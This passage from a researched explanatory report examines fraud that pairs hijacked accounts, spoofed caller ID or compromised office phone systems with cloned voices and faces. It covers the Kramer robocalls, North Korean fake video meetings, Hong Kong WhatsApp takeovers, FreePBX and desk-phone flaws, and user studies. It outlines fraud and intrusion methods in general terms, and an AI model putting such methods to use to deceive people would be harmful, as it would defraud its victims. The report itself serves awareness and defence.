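Under the rule, an honest company that holds its numbers through another carrier can't get an A-level attestation from Lingo, however good its proof. The rule also doesn't stop spoofed calls from going out. Lingo could still have carried Kramer's message under the plan with a B-level attestation.

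### The proceedings against Kramer

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, applied its usual $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the misconduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful. Kramer had not contested the proposed penalty. Fortune (2024) reported that when it proposed the fine, the FCC described it as its first involving generative AI.

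The FCC nevertheless based the fine on the false number, under the law against misleading caller ID. The agency notes that a violation doesn't depend on what the caller says. The cloned voice served as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people. If he had played the same recording from his own number, this law would not have covered it, though other rules on automated calls might have. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that those rules treat a cloned voice as "artificial".

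New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. A jury found him not guilty in June 2025, as reported in Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, making it a meaningless straw poll. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the acquittal casts no doubt on who arranged them.

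The League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, sued in March 2024 together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters. They accused Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting of breaking federal voting and telephone law and two state election laws. The three companies settled in 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting both agreed to report more on spoofing and to train staff to recognise deceptive messages, according to CyberScoop.

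Kramer never appeared, so the court entered a default judgment against him on 21 November 2025. It awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him from running similar campaigns nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), which the judge adopted, explains that his acquittal did not block the civil claims, which arose under different laws and needed less proof. In a default judgment the court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so nobody tested their evidence at a trial. The judgment is therefore a weaker precedent than the League suggests by calling it a "landmark decision".

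Kramer said in December 2025 that he would not pay the voters their $22,500 or the FCC its $6 million. He does not appear to have paid or appealed since then, and the government does not appear to have sued him for the money.

The FCC may have trouble collecting its fine. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that in June 2026, in a case involving AT&T and Verizon, the Court ruled that such FCC orders do not conclusively resolve a dispute and that companies need not pay right away. To force payment, the government has to sue, and Mondaq notes that the law then requires a completely new trial. A court has, however, already ordered Kramer to pay the much smaller sum of $22,500.

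## Cloned faces and voices sent through hijacked messaging accounts

A fraudster who takes over a person's messaging account also receives the replies. Steve Kramer, by contrast, could make Kathy Sullivan's number appear on voters' phones, but anyone who called it reached Sullivan. Since 2025, security companies and police have described several frauds in which an impostor wrote from somebody's real account and then followed up with a fake voice or face. They usually have better evidence that the account was taken over than that AI produced the voice or face.

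### Staged meetings with cryptocurrency executives

Hackers working for North Korea steal cryptocurrency to raise money for the state. Security companies track them under different names. BlueNoroff is part of the larger Lazarus Group and overlaps with a group that Mandiant, Google's security business, calls UNC1069. The hackers have staged fake video meetings since at least mid-2023, according to *Crypto wasted*, a report by the security company Kaspersky.

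The approach usually starts on Telegram, where someone who appears to be an investor or an acquaintance proposes a meeting and sends a link. The link opens an imitation of Zoom or Microsoft Teams with several people already on the screen. The sound or software then seems to fail, and the target installs a supposed fix that is actually malware. The malware can give the hackers passwords, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and the target's Telegram account, which they can use to approach the next person.

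#### The account that sent the invitation

Mandiant investigated an attack of this kind on a financial technology company. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) reports that the hackers wrote from the Telegram account of an executive at a cryptocurrency company. Mandiant found a post on another social media profile in which the executive warned contacts about the hijacking, but it could not reach the executive or verify the claim. The post is still decent evidence of the hijacking, because it came from someone other than the victim of this attack and few executives would invent something so embarrassing.

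Kaspersky's *BlueNoroff targets executives on Windows and macOS using AI-driven tools* (2025) describes the hackers using the accounts of real entrepreneurs and founders "in some cases" and otherwise posing as venture capitalists. In June 2025 the security company Huntress examined a break-in at a cryptocurrency foundation, where an employee had heard from an "external contact" on Telegram. That phrase could refer to a hijacked account, a look-alike account or a stranger.

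The main victim in Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* accepted an emailed invitation from someone posing as a lawyer about five months before the meeting in January 2026. But another target posted a screenshot of a message the hackers had sent from that target's own Telegram account, inviting someone new to a "catch-up". Hijacking is clearly part of the campaign, though nobody has published how often the hackers do it or how much it improves their chances.

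#### The faces on the screen

Victims often describe the people in these meetings as deepfakes. In Mandiant's case, the victim reported seeing what looked like a deepfake video of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive, but the investigators recovered no forensic evidence of AI. In Huntress's case, the employee joined a group meeting with what Huntress calls deepfakes of several of the foundation's leaders. Huntress became involved only after the employee had installed the malicious software, so its description of the meeting presumably comes from the employee.

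Kaspersky's findings are a good reason to treat such descriptions with caution. *Crypto wasted* reports that many victims believed they had watched AI-generated video but had actually watched recordings of earlier victims. The fake meeting page asked each target to turn on their camera, secretly recorded them and sent the footage to the hackers, who played it to other targets. Software that looks for signs of AI should find none in this footage, because it shows a real person.

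The hackers also make synthetic faces. Arctic Wolf recovered more than 950 files from a server the hackers used. Eight images carried a cryptographically signed label, added when they were generated, that identified them as AI-made. Seven were portraits named after real people, each paired with a video of the same name. Arctic Wolf concludes from these and other traces that the hackers put generated faces onto recordings of someone else nodding and gesturing.

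The number of such videos is less clear. Arctic Wolf links the main editing project to 73 videos in one passage and 117 in another, and a project can also contain ordinary footage. Nearly all the other files had no AI label, which fits stolen webcam footage and photographs copied from the web, but editing can also remove a label. Arctic Wolf thinks the people its main victim saw were probably earlier victims, so even the investigation with the best evidence of AI doesn't establish that this victim saw a synthetic face.

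Arctic Wolf used the same server to identify 100 further targets in more than 20 countries. The server still held video recordings of 36 of them. Founders and chief executives, whom others in the industry are likely to recognise, made up 45% of the targets. Each successful attack can therefore give the hackers a new face as well as a new list of contacts.

#### Meetings without sound

The investigators did not confirm a cloned voice in any of these meetings, and the hackers may rarely need one. The employee in Huntress's case could not use the microphone, and the victim in Mandiant's case seemed to have an audio problem. A faked audio problem gives the target a reason to install the "repair". It also explains why the other participants don't answer questions, which they couldn't do if they were recordings.

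Some versions of the meeting page captured video without sound, according to Arctic Wolf, so the hackers could not have replayed a voice from those recordings. Huntress's case may have included speech, since the "deepfakes" told the employee to download an extension, but the link to it came through Telegram. The hackers seem to have used the video mainly to make the chat believable, much as the Arup fraudsters held a short meeting and then continued by message.

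#### Two reported losses

John-Paul Thorbjornsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network THORChain, described a similar meeting. On 4 September 2025 he received a Zoom link from a friend's hijacked Telegram account, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. He wrote that he saw a deepfake of the friend "but couldn't hear anything", so he left and tried another meeting service. Unlike the investigators, he said it was an official Zoom link.

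Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Thorchain founder exploited for $1.35 million* notes that some people doubted Thorbjornsen's story because he immediately used it to promote his own wallet product. Later that week he apparently suffered another loss, of about $1.35 million, which public transaction records confirmed. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, connected the thieves to North Korea. The transactions show that the money moved, but the only evidence for the hijacked account and the deepfake is Thorbjornsen's word. He may well have seen a stolen recording of his friend rather than a deepfake.

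An investor named Farooq lost the contents of six wallets in June 2025 after a similar request to install an update. According to ForkLog, he said the thief kept chatting calmly with him on Telegram during the attack, using an acquaintance's hijacked account. Nobody has confirmed that a synthetic face or voice was used in his case. The familiar chat may have mattered more, because it kept him talking while the thief emptied the wallets.

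### Voice messages from WhatsApp accounts in Hong Kong

A Hong Kong merchant who wanted to buy equipment for creating, or "mining", cryptocurrency negotiated over WhatsApp with what seemed to be a company in mainland China. Lo reports in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* that the merchant received voice messages with instructions, apparently from the company's finance manager. The merchant followed them and sent about HK$145 million (roughly $18.6 million) in cryptocurrency in three transfers. It was the costliest scam in the police's figures for the week of 20 to 26 January 2025.

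Police found that the real finance manager had opened a bogus WhatsApp page on a laptop, according to Bangkok Post's *Hong Kongers lose B870m to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*. They said fraudsters were "likely to have compromised the WhatsApp account" and had used AI to mimic the manager's voice.

The bogus page explains how fraudsters could have got into the account, though police were inferring this, as their word "likely" shows. They published no comparable evidence that AI was used. A human mimic could have recorded the messages, and if the merchant had never spoken to the manager, almost any plausible voice would have worked.

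When the fraudsters took over also matters, but it isn't clear from the published reports. If the merchant had already been dealing with the real manager, the false instructions would have appeared in the same chat, in the middle of a genuine purchase. If the fraudsters ran the negotiation from the start, the merchant had no earlier conversation to trust, and a look-alike account might have worked nearly as well.

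#### The father who needed a transfer

A case that police publicised on 29 July 2026 has a clearer sequence. Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港有騙徒偽裝受害者父親發訊息詐騙千萬港元* (2026) reports that fraudsters first stole a man's WhatsApp account and then sent voice messages to his son. In the first message, they claimed that the father urgently needed HK$1 million to send to a friend. The son thought the voice and manner of speaking were extremely like his father's, and he paid. The fraudsters then asked for another HK$2 million and made further requests under various pretexts.

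The fraudsters disappeared once the son said his savings account was empty. He had lost more than HK$10 million (about $1.3 million) and learned of the fraud only when police contacted him.

Police warned that fraudsters "may" use AI to fake the voices of people close to a victim. In August, *WhatsApp hijacking cases surge*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and *Do not blindly trust voice messages*, on the technology site TechRadar, stated as fact that the voice in this case was synthetic. No analysis of the recordings is public. Cloning is still the most likely explanation. The son knew the voice well, and the requests were specific and new, so the fraudsters could hardly have replayed old messages.

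### What a hijacked account adds

A message from a hijacked account, unlike one from a look-alike account, appears under the name the recipient saved, often below years of ordinary conversation. According to The Standard, Hong Kong police superintendent Rachel Hui said that scammers study a person's chat history to imitate their style. Old messages may also mention an unpaid invoice or a planned trip, which the scammer can bring up.

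A fraudster who links an extra device to a WhatsApp account usually gets its recent chats, but one who registers the number on another phone generally gets no old messages without a backup. The recipient sees the old conversation either way, because it is stored on the recipient's own phone.

A hijacker also gains access to the owner's family and work groups, where other members already accept the account as genuine. Fraudsters can exploit the same trust by creating their own groups. Sing Tao Daily's *WhatsApp帳戶騎劫 騙徒開設假工作群組 虛擬貨幣公司逾400萬港元被轉走* (2026) reports that fraudsters used a fake work group to pose as a client and took more than HK$4 million from a cryptocurrency company.

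Fraudsters can use earlier voice messages as the short recording that a cloning system needs, or they can send the same messages again. Police haven't said where the fraudsters got their samples in the cases above.

The Standard describes a case in which a scammer hijacked a parent's WhatsApp account, copied old voice messages from the daughter and deleted the chat with her. The scammer then set up a new contact with the daughter's picture and nickname, asked for HK$200,000 and sent some of the old messages as proof. A bank employee suggested ringing the daughter, and the bank stopped the transfer.

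The voice in that case was genuine, so even a perfect test for cloned speech would have passed it. The scammer used a look-alike contact and had removed the real chat that might have exposed it. The hijacked account belonged to the person receiving the request, not to the supposed sender as in the father's case.

Fraud through a hijacked account doesn't always require a cloned voice. A financial manager at an investment company lost HK$12.2 million by following instructions sent from his supervisor's hijacked account, and The Standard's report of the case mentions no voice message.

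A familiar account is good evidence that an ordinary message is genuine, since most accounts are controlled by their owners, but it is much weaker evidence that an unusual request is. Suppose that hijackers control one in 3,000 of the accounts people know and always ask for an urgent transfer to an unfamiliar bank account. If one genuine contact in 3,000 makes the same request over the same period, about half of these requests will be fraudulent.

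### Why encryption does not identify the sender

WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption. The sender's app scrambles each message so that only the devices in the chat can unscramble it. The company's servers carry the message but can't read it, and someone who intercepts it on the way can't read it or alter it unnoticed. (Telegram offers this protection only in its optional "secret chats".)

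The "ends" are devices, however, not people. If a fraudster has linked a computer to the finance manager's account, that computer becomes one of the ends. The app encrypts a cloned voice message from it just as it would encrypt the manager's own, and the merchant's phone decrypts it normally. The merchant can be confident that nobody replaced the recording on the way, but the encryption doesn't show who made it.

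Encryption also prevents WhatsApp's owner, Meta, from routinely listening to voice messages on its servers for signs of cloning, but the company can look for suspicious behaviour. Philip Chua, a policy director at Meta, said AI already helps the company remove accounts and block suspicious attempts to link a device, according to RTHK's *Warning for WhatsApp users as hijacking scams jump* (2026).

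### How common the takeovers are

Hong Kong police handled 1,993 WhatsApp hijacking cases between January and July 2026, RTHK reports. That was 170% more than in the same months of 2025 and more than the 1,669 cases in all of 2025. Victims lost HK$146.3 million, an average of about HK$73,000 per case, though most lost between a few thousand and tens of thousands of Hong Kong dollars.

The total loss was 22.7% lower than a year earlier, even though the number of cases had nearly tripled. The merchant's HK$145 million loss may explain the drop. The percentages imply losses of about HK$189 million in the first seven months of 2025, so if police counted his case as a hijacking, it made up about three quarters of that total. Without it, losses would have more than tripled in 2026. Police warned people not to mistake the lower total for better security.

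Police reported more than 150 cases in two weeks at the end of July, with losses above HK$26 million. In mid-October, they again reported more than 150 cases in two weeks, with losses above HK$15 million, according to Sing Tao Daily.

Few of these cases seem to involve a known deepfake. A government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) records no deepfake-related scams from January to May 2026, while thefts of online accounts rose. Some cloned voices may be missing from that count, because a victim who deletes a voice message or takes it for a good imitation gives police little to classify. But the count is also consistent with Chief Inspector Alvin Wong's statement to RTHK that the scammers were using no new technology to take over accounts. They sent text messages claiming there was a problem with the account, which led people to a fake page.

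### Preventing a takeover and recovering the account

Most of the account takeovers that Hong Kong police describe begin with phishing, in which the attacker uses a fake message or website to trick the owner into giving away a code or approving another device. In the North Korean campaigns, malware on the owner's computer can steal access to Telegram directly. The remedy depends on how the account was taken over.

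To prevent phishing, Hong Kong police advise people to turn on two-step verification, which adds a PIN to the code sent by text message, and never to share the PIN or the code. They also advise logging out of linked devices regularly and phoning any contact who asks for money. Kaspersky tells companies to consider that a trusted contact's account may have been hijacked and to check through another channel before opening files or links.

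Someone who has lost a WhatsApp account can generally recover it by registering the number again on their own phone, because the new code goes to their SIM card. This should log out a thief who had registered the number elsewhere. If the thief has set a PIN, the owner may have to wait several days. The owner should also remove unfamiliar linked devices and warn contacts by another route, as the executive in Mandiant's case did, since a warning from the account itself could come from the thief.

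Recovering the account isn't enough after a malware attack. The hackers in Arctic Wolf's main case kept their access for 66 days. If the owner had typed a new password on the same computer during that time, the hackers might have stolen it too.

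## Office phone systems and meeting platforms

A hijacked office phone system can give a fraudster the numbers of a whole company, from the switchboard to the finance director's desk, while a hijacked WhatsApp account gives them only one person's name and number. Criminals break into office phone systems, and researchers have shown how a cloned voice might make such a break-in worse. There appears to be no confirmed public case in which a criminal combined a break-in with a cloned voice.

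### Why the network treats the call as genuine

A private branch exchange (PBX) links a company's desk phones to one another and to the public phone network. It used to be a cabinet in the office, but now it is often a program on an ordinary server, linked to the phone company over the internet. Many companies have replaced their own exchange with a service rented from a cloud provider, which staff log in to from a desk phone, a laptop or an app.

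In all these arrangements the phone company recognises its customer by the connection or the login. If an intruder controls the exchange and rings the accounts clerk from the finance director's extension, the call goes out on the employer's own line and number, so the phone company is correct to give it an A attestation.

If the clerk's phone is on the same exchange, the call doesn't have to go through a phone company. Nobody signs it or checks a signature, and her phone shows an internal extension, which most employees would trust more than an outside number.

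### The FBI's warning of 2008

Voice phishing, or vishing, is the use of phone calls to trick people into giving up personal information. On 5 December 2008 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned that hackers were vishing through other people's office phone exchanges, which ran early versions of Asterisk, a free and widely used program. A hacked exchange could place thousands of calls to consumers within an hour, according to IC3's *New Technique Utilizing Private Branch Exchange (PBX) Systems to Conduct Vishing Attacks* (2008). Digium, the company behind Asterisk, had explained in March how to fix the problem by upgrading or reconfiguring the software. The FBI (2008) repeated the warning in a press release on 9 December.

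Todd (2008), who directed Asterisk's open-source community for Digium, called the FBI's warning about Asterisk "fairly vaguely worded" in *IC3/FBI security announcement*. Digium didn't know what the warning referred to, and Todd had spent the weekend leaving messages on IC3's voicemail. Computerworld's *Feds issue confusing warning about Asterisk* criticized IC3 for not identifying the flaw, the hackers or the source of its information, and an FBI spokesman acknowledged the shortcomings. IC3 apparently revised the warning later, because the surviving notice names Digium's March advisory.

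Digium then confirmed that the FBI had meant an old bug and called it extremely difficult to exploit, according to Slashdot's *FBI Vaguely Warns of Asterisk Vishing Vulnerability* (2008). Digium had a commercial reason to play the problem down. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, wrote in a note on that year's Asterisk flaws that hackers had already used flaws of this type to set up automated vishing. So the practice was probably real, but the FBI's figure of thousands of calls an hour is harder to trust.

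It is also unclear what number the consumers saw, since IC3's definition of vishing includes spoofed caller ID. If the hackers displayed a bank's number, the hacked company's reputation did not make the calls more persuasive, and the hackers wanted its exchange only to make free calls that would be traced to the company instead of to them. The 2008 warning is therefore weak evidence that a compromised exchange makes a caller more believable.

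### Hacked exchanges in 2026

The best-documented recent break-ins involve FreePBX, a popular program for running office phone systems that is built on Asterisk. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that looks for compromised machines on the internet, tracked more than 900 FreePBX systems hacked in a wave of attacks in January 2026, according to HEAL Security. More than 700 were still infected in May. The United States had by far the most infected systems, followed by Brazil, Canada and Germany, according to heise online's *Hundreds of infected FreePBX instances online*.

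The flaw behind the January attacks, CVE-2025-64328, affects versions 17.0.2.36 to 17.0.3 of FreePBX's Endpoint Manager component, according to a notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. The intruders leave a way back in, so a company that updates the software also has to check whether they already have access.

The security company Cyble analysed a later campaign by the same group, which researchers call INJ3CTOR3, and found that the hackers' software placed calls over the victims' own lines. The purpose is toll fraud, in which the hackers call premium-rate numbers they control and the phone company bills the victim. The bill is good evidence that the phone network treats an intruder's calls as the victim's own.

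Researchers reported no cloned voices in these attacks and no attempt to deceive the person answering. Toll fraud makes money without persuading anyone. Daily Security Review's *INJ3CTOR3 Deploys JOMANGY Webshell in FreePBX Campaign* notes that victims tend to discover toll fraud late, even though it runs up charges. A single local call to an accounts clerk would add almost nothing to the phone bill and would be much easier to miss.

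### Flaws in desk phones

An intruder may also take over a single phone. On 18 February 2026 the security company Rapid7 disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2026-2329, in all six models of Grandstream's GXP1600 series. An attacker who could reach one of these phones over the network could take complete control of it without a password. SecurityWeek reports that small and medium-sized businesses are the main users of these basic desk phones.

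Rapid7 built software to demonstrate the takeover and the theft of login details stored on the phone, according to Help Net Security's *Bug in widely used VoIP phones allows stealthy network footholds, call interception*. Its researchers said an attacker could also intercept incoming and outgoing calls. Rapid7's *The Phone is Listening* (2026) describes how the user would still hear a dial tone and see the display light up. Grandstream has released corrected firmware. The public vulnerability record, GCVE (2026), listed a proof of concept and no active attacks, but that assessment dates from the day of disclosure and doesn't cover later attacks.

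The stolen login details could help an attacker impersonate a customer, because a phone service that identifies customers by their login can't distinguish the customer from anyone else using it. Interception is a separate problem, because an employee who doubts a call and rings back from the same compromised phone may still be talking over a line the attacker controls.

HP's Poly office phones had two comparable flaws. In March 2026 ADGM warned that one of them, CVE-2026-0754, could let an unauthorised device pass for a company's phone on services with lax checks, and listed the corrected versions. On 1 June HP announced the other, CVE-2026-0826, which allowed a remote attacker to take control of some VVX and Trio phones. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *HP security advisory (AV26-539)* (2026) listed new software for three Trio models but marked the VVX update as pending.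 Rapid7, whose researcher Stephen Fewer discovered the flaw, now lists it as fixed.

Rapid7 also warned that a compromised phone in an executive's office could collect clean recordings for voice cloning, but it gave no example of anyone doing this. A chief executive who gives interviews already has plenty of speech online, so secret recordings would be most useful for cloning people who rarely speak in public, such as a finance manager. A fraudster may gain more from hearing those people discuss pending deals on the phone than from cloning their voices.

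### False names in Microsoft Teams

On a meeting platform such as Microsoft Teams, employees expect the name on an incoming call to come from the company's own system. Charikov and Vanunu (2025), in *Exploiting Microsoft Teams*, showed that an outside guest or a malicious insider could change that name. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported four flaws to Microsoft on 23 March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the report two days later, confirmed the behaviour on 18 April and then fixed the flaws one at a time.

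| What an attacker could do | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Change a sent message without the usual "Edited" label | 8 May 2024 |
| Change the name shown at the top of a private chat | 31 July 2024 |
| Put a false sender's name on a message notification | 13 September 2024 |
| Put a false caller's name on a voice or video call | October 2025 |

The call flaw would have suited a cloned voice best, and Microsoft took about 19 months to fix it. Users didn't have to do anything to get the fixes. Only the notification flaw has a public tracking number, CVE-2024-38197, and Microsoft rated it as medium severity. (A shorter blog post by Check Point applies the number to all four, but the detailed research report is probably right.)

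Charikov and Vanunu describe how criminals might use the flaws, but they name no victims and didn't test a cloned voice. They also don't mention whether Teams still marked a guest as "External" under the false name. This matters somewhat because an attentive employee should find that label odd on a chief executive.

These flaws had more in common with caller ID spoofing than with endpoint compromise. The attacker used one account and Teams displayed another name, so Microsoft could correct the display. That fix doesn't help when an attacker logs in to the finance director's real account. The message-editing flaw instead affected the history that a careful employee might check to see what somebody had agreed.

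The WPP impostors and the North Korean hackers staged their meetings without any reported use of such flaws.

### The voice in the Retool breach

Retool sells software that companies use to build internal tools. On 27 August 2023, several of its employees received text messages from someone posing as a member of the IT team. One of them followed the link in the message and logged in on a fake login page. The attacker then called that employee, claimed to be one of the IT staff and, according to Retool, "deepfaked our employee's actual voice".

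The caller knew the office's floor plan, the names of colleagues and some internal procedures. The employee grew increasingly suspicious during the call but still read out one additional login code. That code let the attacker add a device to the employee's work account and get into the employee's Google account, which held backups of the codes for other systems. The attacker then took over the accounts of 27 Retool customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry.

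Retool published no recording or technical analysis of the voice and didn't explain how it knew the voice was synthetic. Presumably the employee said the caller sounded like the real colleague, but Retool didn't say how well the two knew each other. A company explaining a breach may also prefer to describe its attacker as sophisticated. But Retool was working with police and an outside forensics firm, so it may have had evidence it kept private. A later review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, still describes the attacker as unidentified.

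Retool didn't report what number the employee saw, and nothing in its account suggests that the attacker had taken over a colleague's phone or the company's phone system. The attacker made the call to get into the company's systems, so the voice helped produce the compromise. The amplification argument assumes the reverse order, in which a compromise comes first and makes the voice more convincing.

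Retool recommended hardware security keys, small devices that verify a login without producing a code. An employee who used one would have had no code to read out to the caller, however familiar the voice sounded.

### A cloned voice inside a real call

An IBM experiment comes closest to combining voice cloning with a compromised phone system. Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes a program that intercepts a live conversation between two people. It passes on nearly everything they say, but when one of them gives a bank account number, it substitutes another number in a clone of that person's voice. The false number used in the test did not belong to a real account. Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* (2024) described the result as a way to hijack calls through a compromised phone or calling service.

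This would be harder to catch than an impostor because only the digits are false. The finance director really is on the line, sounds like herself and can answer questions about last week's meeting.

IBM's experiment assumed that an attacker already had access to the call, so IBM did not break into a phone or an exchange. Lee names malware on a phone and a compromised internet calling service as possible routes. The program caused delays that IBM had to disguise, though faster software has probably reduced them since then, and the clone had to match the speaker's tone and pace. Lee writes that the speakers didn't realise what was happening, but he doesn't say who they were or how many took part, so the experiment shows that the substitution is possible but not how often it would succeed.

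### Why there is no confirmed case of both

The table separates control of a real phone, exchange or account from the use of a synthetic voice.

| Case | Control of a genuine endpoint | Synthetic voice | Crime or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk exchanges, 2008 | Reported by the FBI, with few details | None reported | Crime |
| FreePBX exchanges, 2026 | Yes, more than 900 systems | None reported | Crime |
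| Grandstream phones, 2026 | Yes | None | Demonstration |
| Microsoft Teams, 2024 to 2025 | No, only a false name | None | Demonstration |
| IBM's altered call, 2024 | Assumed | Yes | Demonstration |
| Retool, 2023 | None reported before the call | Alleged by the company | Crime |

The claim that compromised office phones amplify cloned-voice fraud is therefore a prediction. It is reasonable because the wrong number or channel helped expose the impostors at Ferrari and LastPass, and a call from the chief executive's real extension would not have given that clue. But nobody has measured how many more people would believe such a call.

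Some cases could be going unnoticed because records are poor. Office phones almost never run security software, and Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-0826 (CVSS 9.2)* notes that security teams typically can't see what the phones are doing. A fraudulent call from a hacked exchange leaves a record that looks like the record of any other call from that extension. Published accounts of several large frauds also omit the number the victim saw, so investigators may know of compromised phones that the public doesn't.

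Poor records could hide a handful of such frauds, but the lack of known cases is evidence against dozens. If only one in ten ever became public, there would be about a one in three chance of hearing of none out of ten, and about a one in 24 chance of hearing of none out of thirty. The evidence against dozens would be weaker if an even smaller share became public.

Easier methods than hacking an office phone exchange seem to explain more of the fraud. Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*, reports that the group in the New York case allegedly told employees to contact its false lawyers, which didn't require a hacked exchange.

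The group's success rate was perhaps one target in a hundred. If breaking into one chosen company's phone system took as much work as emailing and phoning a hundred companies, the break-in would have to make the fraud nearly certain to succeed just to be equally worthwhile. Hijacking a messaging account, which Hong Kong fraudsters do with a text message and a fake web page, probably also takes less work than breaking into a phone system.

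This reasoning about cost applies less to the hackers who already control hundreds of FreePBX systems, since they could place a call in a cloned voice at almost no extra cost. But their victims are whichever companies happened to run the faulty software. To defraud one of them with such a call, the hackers would need to find an employee who can approve a large payment, a recording of the right boss and a believable reason for the transfer, none of which they need to call a premium-rate number.

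## Experiments on displayed identity and cloned voices

No confirmed fraud has combined a compromised phone system with a cloned voice, so the best evidence on the combination would come from experiments. Some experiments have tested how people respond to the number or name on the screen, and others have tested how well people recognise a cloned voice, but very few have tested both together.

### A phishing test on 3,000 office phones

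*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which an automatic dialler rang 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University over one working week in March 2017. The staff and academics whose phones rang knew nothing about the test. A recorded message asked them to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a key, not which one. It then told them about the study and asked whether the call had convinced them.

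The researchers randomly split the phones into ten groups of 300 and varied the call slightly between groups. They counted as "possibly tricked" anyone who entered digits and did not say afterwards that they were unconvinced. About 3.7% of the 3,000 were possibly tricked. Most calls went to voicemail, so the rate was higher among people who heard the message.

| What varied | Possibly tricked, first version | Possibly tricked, second version | Statistically significant? |
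|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed caller and story | Tax authority: 0.5% | University payroll: 6.5% | Yes |
| Area code | Washington: 0.7% | Toll-free: 4.0% | Yes, narrowly |
| Gender of the voice | Male: 0.7% | Female: 3.3% | No |
| Caller name | None: 7.0% | "W-2 Administration": 10.3% | No |
| Type of voice | Synthetic: 0.7% | Human: 2.0% | No |
| Accent | Indian: 1.0% | American: 2.0% | No |
| Motive | Reward: 3.2% | Fear: 3.8% | No |

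The last column allows for the fact that seven comparisons give chance seven opportunities to produce a striking result.

The story made the biggest difference, but the first row slightly overstates its effect because the payroll calls also came from a local number, while the tax calls came from a Washington one. When both threats came from a local number, the tax call possibly tricked 2% of its group and the payroll call 7%. That gap is still large and unlikely to be due to chance.

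The caller-name test comes closest to a compromised office phone. The university's telephone office added an invented department, "W-2 Administration" (a W-2 is an American wage and tax form), to its internal directory, so the name appeared on one group's phones. The call possibly tricked 31 people in that group and 21 in the group that saw only a number. With groups this small, the result is compatible with the name changing the share of people tricked by anything from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about eight. If everyone who entered digits is counted, the gap shrinks to 35 against 30.

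The paper's abstract nevertheless lists spoofed caller ID as having a significant effect. The analysis supports this only for the toll-free area code, and that comparison depends on a Washington group in which just two people fell for the call. The researchers also never spoofed a number. The study is therefore often a poor source for the claim that a trusted caller ID makes people comply, although it doesn't refute the claim. Employees had never heard of "W-2 Administration", and the name of their own finance director might have had a much larger effect.

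Three of those who explained why they had believed the payroll call said that it came from a university number, although the phone showed an outside number. Three others gave the outside number as a reason for doubting the call.

The payroll calls used synthetic speech from 2017, which probably sounded robotic. Even so, these calls, which told a story about the listener's pay, worked better than calls in which a human voice made a threat from the tax authority.

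### Names, marks and warnings on the screen

A fraudster can persuade someone by phone only if that person answers. In *Are You Going to Answer That?*, Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020) showed mock incoming calls to 34 people at a university, who chose whether to accept each one. Two of the six numbers belonged to people the participant spoke to regularly. The researchers combined each number with five screen designs and showed every combination six times.

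| Screen design | Familiar numbers accepted | Unfamiliar numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call screen | 100% | 35% |
| "Authenticated Call" label | 100% | 42% |
| Spam warning that kept the caller's name | 65% | 5% |
| Red spam warning without the name | 34% | 3% |

The "Authenticated Call" label could not increase acceptance of calls from familiar numbers, because participants already accepted all of those calls with the ordinary screen. People seem to treat a name from their own contact list as sufficient proof of who is calling. For unfamiliar numbers, acceptance was seven percentage points higher with the label, but this difference was not statistically significant in the direct comparison of acceptance rates.

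Participants also accepted calls from familiar names surprisingly often despite a warning. The two warnings differed in colour and layout as well as in whether they showed the name, so the name may not explain the whole gap between 65% and 34%. Participants became less cautious with practice. They accepted about a quarter of the familiar calls that carried the red warning in the first round, and more than 40% by the third. One participant explained that some of the calls marked as spam were from friends. Accepting a mock call had no bad consequences, so people would probably learn to ignore a warning more slowly in real life, although false alarms on a real phone could have a similar effect.

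The wording of a warning also affects whether people answer. In industry tests summarised in TransNexus's *ATIS report on framework to display verified caller ID*, people picked up 30% of calls that showed only a phone number, 24% of those marked "Caller Not Verified" and 11% of those marked "Possible Fraud". A phone company that receives an unsigned call can truthfully use only the milder warning, "Caller Not Verified", which deterred fewer people from answering.

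Edwards and colleagues tested a positive mark, a green circle with a "V" and the words "Verified Number". According to *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), the mark helped people decide to trust a call but did not help them work out whether the caller meant to cheat them. This weakness is to be expected because an A attestation doesn't cover the caller's intentions.

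These studies measured answering or trust. They don't show how many people would go on to send money.

### How often a clone passes for the real person

A clone of a director's voice has to sound both human and like the director. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested these two qualities separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. The clips in the study averaged about five seconds.

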